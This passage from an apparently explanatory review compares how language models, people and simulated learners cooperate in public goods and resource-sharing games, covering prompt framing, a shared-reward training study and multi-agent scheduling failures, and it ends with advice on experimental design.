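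One-round tests can give a misleading ranking of how cooperative models are. In the public goods game, the versions with further training cooperated 9 points more than the fine-tuned ones in a single round but 1 point less in repeated play. This difference varied widely between model families.

In another test, Liu and colleagues gave the models scripted histories and asked for one decision, telling them either that this was the last round or that there was a 99% chance of another. Contributing in the last round cannot bring later benefits, yet the models contributed 74% of the time then and 73% when the game was likely to continue. Fear of losing future cooperation therefore explains little of their behaviour in this game. In a game about sharing a common resource, the same instruction raised restraint by 15 points.

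Showing the models real records of play had a larger effect. In groups of three and five, this reduced contributions by 16 points in the fine-tuned models and by 12 points in those with further training, even in a last round. Like people in many experiments, the models seem to respond to how others have behaved even when responding can't benefit them. Hiding the records also shortens the prompt, which could explain some of the difference.

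The language models may also know the game already. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues called it a public goods game in their instructions, and agents in groups where cooperation collapsed were much more likely than cooperative agents to justify their choices by the Nash equilibrium. A model that has read about the game can repeat the textbook prediction without learning from the payoffs. Partly for this reason, Li and Shirado avoided naming the game and hid the number of rounds, but a model could still recognize the payoffs. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues replaced the instructions with a story for Llama and o1-mini, one model continued to cooperate and the other continued to defect.

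### Training on a shared reward

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents that all received the same reward. They then tested saved versions of the model on a public goods game that was not in its training. An agent that shares its team's reward gains nothing by free riding on the team, so one might expect it to cooperate more as training continues.

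Contributions instead rose from 49% of the agents' money after 50 training steps to 81% after 100, then fell to 31% after 150 and ended at 50–53%. Every version contributed generously at the start of the game. In the later versions, cooperation then broke down, and in 71% of runs nobody contributed in the final round. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout training.

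The shared reward applied to other tasks, so the model had to transfer whatever it had learned about teamwork to the public goods game, and evidently it did not do so reliably. The agents' written reasoning did not become more self-interested across Zarov and colleagues' tests. In a related coordination game, the agents increasingly cited the risk that others would not cooperate. A researcher who tested only the step 100 version would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who tested only the step 150 version.

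The closest language-model counterpart to a simulated learner would be a model trained on its own payoffs in the public goods game, but none of these experiments trained one.

### When poor group results are not free riding

Researchers have mostly tested newer models on more realistic tasks. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, in 77 scenarios where several users' requests competed for a shared resource. In one environment, 4 to 16 agents shared a computing budget, and each ran jobs for a different researcher. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% when a single agent served all the researchers.

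The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. This resembles free riding in a large group, but the task had no multiplier and offered no simple gain from defecting, and an agent that did nothing also failed its own user. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size.

In another environment, agents had to book urgent patients into a full clinic calendar. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases with ordinary instructions. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from any caller and to book before ending the call, the figure rose to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. These instructions did not change anyone's payoffs, so much of the original failure came from agents not knowing what to do or not following through. A researcher who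 looked only at a contribution rate could not tell these problems from selfishness.

### Giving all three the same game

To compare learners, people and language models, an experimenter should use the same group size, multiplier and number of rounds for all three. Most human experiments are short, and a simulated learner with a small step size will hardly have changed after 16 rounds. If the learners need thousands of rounds, the experimenter can still compare the shapes of the declines in contributions, but should also report the difference in speed as a result.

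Each kind of player should also play a version in which contributing is dominant. For a group of five, this means playing with a multiplier of 6 as well as 3. An accurate learner defects at 3 and contributes at 6. A language model that repeats the textbook answer may defect in both versions, and one that contributes in both is not responding to the payoffs.

Researchers can also run the black-box game with language models. The prompt can describe an investment with an unknown return and list the model's past choices and payoffs, without mentioning other players. If contributions differ from those in the ordinary game, the model was responding to the social description or to its knowledge of the game. If contributions fall over the rounds of the black-box game, the model can learn from payoffs in its prompt much as people did.

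Researchers need to test the language models with several prompts, including one that asks for the highest personal payoff, one that asks for the highest group payoff, and one that states no goal. The first gives the fair comparison with an ordinary Q-learner. In a one-round game with a multiplier of 3, contributing is a mistake under the first prompt but follows the instructions under the second.
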